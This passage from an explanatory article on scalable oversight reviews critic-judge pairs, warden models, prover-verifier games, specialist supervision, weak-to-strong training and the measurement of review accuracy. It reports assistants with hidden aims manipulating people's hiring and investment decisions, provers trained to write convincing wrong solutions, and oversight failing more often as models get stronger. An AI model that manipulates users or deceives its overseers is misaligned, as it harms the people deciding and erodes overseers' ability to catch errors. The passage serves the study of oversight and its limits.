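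The other two pairs gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as an opinion instead of checking it. A good critic might name an input on which a program fails, and a judge who works through that input learns something regardless of how persuasive the critic is. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. With only five pairs, they could not fully separate the effects of these two conditions from the effect of the models' overall capability.

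The judges' score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer therefore scores badly even when the model is nearly always right, so the improvement does not show whether these judges are right more often than someone who accepts everything.

#### A second model that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a second model to protect people from a manipulative assistant. 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI assistant. Two of the four assistants had a hidden aim. For some participants, a weaker model called a warden also read the conversation and could send them private warnings.

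When the assistant was manipulative, people made the decision it was steering them toward in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. But the warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

Half of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative, presumably a far higher share than most people encounter. If 10 of 1,000 conversations involved a manipulative assistant, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions (10 × 0.35) and spoil about 85 good ones (990 × 0.086). If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm only where at least a fifth of assistants were manipulative. The real threshold may be lower, because some people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder lost little by offering it the specific files instead, while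 a manipulated investment could cost a great deal.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) learns to tell which are correct. Developers reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. They also train it to produce wrong solutions that look right, so the verifier learns to catch them. Kirchner and colleagues used such games in 2024 to make models' solutions more legible, according to Elasky and colleagues.

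The main weakness is that the game rewards reasoning the verifier can follow, which is not the same as reaching a true conclusion. A correct argument that is too difficult for the verifier gets no reward, as with training on human approval. Developers also need to know which solutions are wrong while the verifier is learning, so they have to train it on problems they can already score.

A checkable answer helps only if someone checks it properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a model that tries to prove its answer to a person over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and five independent checks at most 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400.

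The five checks may not be independent, since a person who has seen four claims pass may check the fifth carelessly. The overseer would also have to measure both rates for the specific task, using claims known to be true or false.

### Splitting a question among specialists

Specialists can often rule out a wrong answer even when they don't know the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

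Their method needs multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. Then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

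When a specialist rules out one wrong option on a four-option question, a system that avoids that option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The 20-point difference comes from wrong answers that the specialist happened not to rule out, since a wrong answer has a two-in-three chance of being one of the other two wrong options.

Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the right answer, so the method needs more judgements. When accuracy is 70% and each question has four options, about 390 of these judgements give as precise an estimate as knowing the right answer to 100 questions. Yin and colleagues used the method to estimate the accuracy of language models, including on finance and medical questions, and then used the estimates to improve an AI agent automatically.

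The formula magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the options they rule out are correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's, q falls from 90% to 87% and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. The method also assumes a fixed list with exactly one right answer, and nobody can write such a list for a legal strategy.

A specialist can give the overseer a good reason to reject an individual answer, but not to accept it. The estimate is more useful for deciding in advance whether to defer to the system on questions of that type.

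### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on answers from a weaker supervisor, accepting that some will be wrong. They hope the model will outperform the supervisor by using knowledge it already has. Burns and colleagues tested this with a weaker AI model as the supervisor, and Elasky and colleagues cite this study as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

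Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work because some mistakes are hard to learn. If the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 medical cases at random, the strong model finds no pattern in the errors and may learn the correct rule from the other 800. If the supervisor always mistakes the same rare disease for a common one, the model can learn that mistake as easily as it learns the correct diagnoses. Raters who prefer familiar-looking answers make consistent errors like this.

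After weak-to-strong training, the overseer must still decide whether a model that disagrees with its supervisor has surpassed the supervisor or is wrong.

### Estimating a default when outcomes are missing

To decide whether to defer to a model by default, an overseer needs to know how often the model is right, how many of its errors reviewers correct, and how many of its correct answers they replace with wrong ones. The overseer can estimate these rates in three practical ways without scoring the real answers.

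#### Seeded questions

An organisation can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. Suppose a law firm includes 200 such questions over a year and the model gets 180 right. Reviewers correct 10 of its errors but replace 20 of its right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 170 right. The firm has some reason to defer to the model by default. But it should keep collecting results, because if overrides were as likely to help as to harm, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

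The seeded questions must be similar enough to the real ones that neither the reviewers nor the model can distinguish them. Published cases are risky because their answers may be in the model's training data. The firm could use unpublished past cases or pay specialists to write new ones.

#### Delayed outcomes

Some answers can be scored later. The firm can record the model's advice and the reviewer's opinion now, then compare both with the court's ruling. A research group can do the same with a plan, and may learn something within weeks if the first experiment fails.

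Simple disputes tend to end sooner than complicated ones, so a firm that scores only the first year's results may overestimate the model. The firm also won't learn how the advice it rejected would have turned out, just as managers don't learn how the applicants they never hired would have performed. By the time a five-year case ends, the firm will be using a different model.

#### Hard tasks whose answers experts hold

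Bowman and colleagues recommend *sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed. Researchers choose a task on which the model performs better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method being tested, until they believe they can rely on the result. The experts don't help them and only score the result at the end.

The 2022 experiment tested an easier case, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. When answers cannot be scored, an overseer has to decide whether the method is reliable without that feedback. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of their ten participants, who did too well unaided to count as non-experts.

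Recchia and colleagues urge researchers to test whether an oversight method still works as problems get harder. The invented results below show why testing at one level of difficulty is not enough.

| Invented example | Model right | Errors rescued | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | **95%** | 60% | 5% | 93% | Defer |
| Hard questions | 80% | 50% | 10% | **82%** | Review |
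| Hardest questions | **65%** | 20% | 15% | 62% | Defer |

On the hard questions, the model makes enough errors, and reviewers catch enough of them, to make review worthwhile. On the hardest questions, the model is less reliable, but reviewers can hardly tell when it is wrong. Deferring is then slightly better than overriding, although an organisation should probably avoid acting on an answer with a 35% chance of being wrong if it can. Someone who tested only the first two levels would have expected review to become more useful as the questions got harder.

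#### From test questions to the real ones

Most experiments in this section used questions with a few fixed options that a person could judge in minutes. But a legal strategy or a research plan can go wrong in many ways, be partly right, and take weeks to examine. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, many of the people who caught errors did so because the model contradicted itself. They would not have had that clue if the model had been consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

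An oversight method may also become less effective as the model it oversees gets stronger. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight contest in 2025, and Elasky and colleagues report that oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. An organisation that tested its reviewers against last year's model cannot assume that they will catch as many errors in this year's.

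Experts know the answers only to questions that people have already solved. For unsolved questions, an overseer has to extrapolate from the machine's scores on easier ones, and those scores cannot show where the trend will stop.
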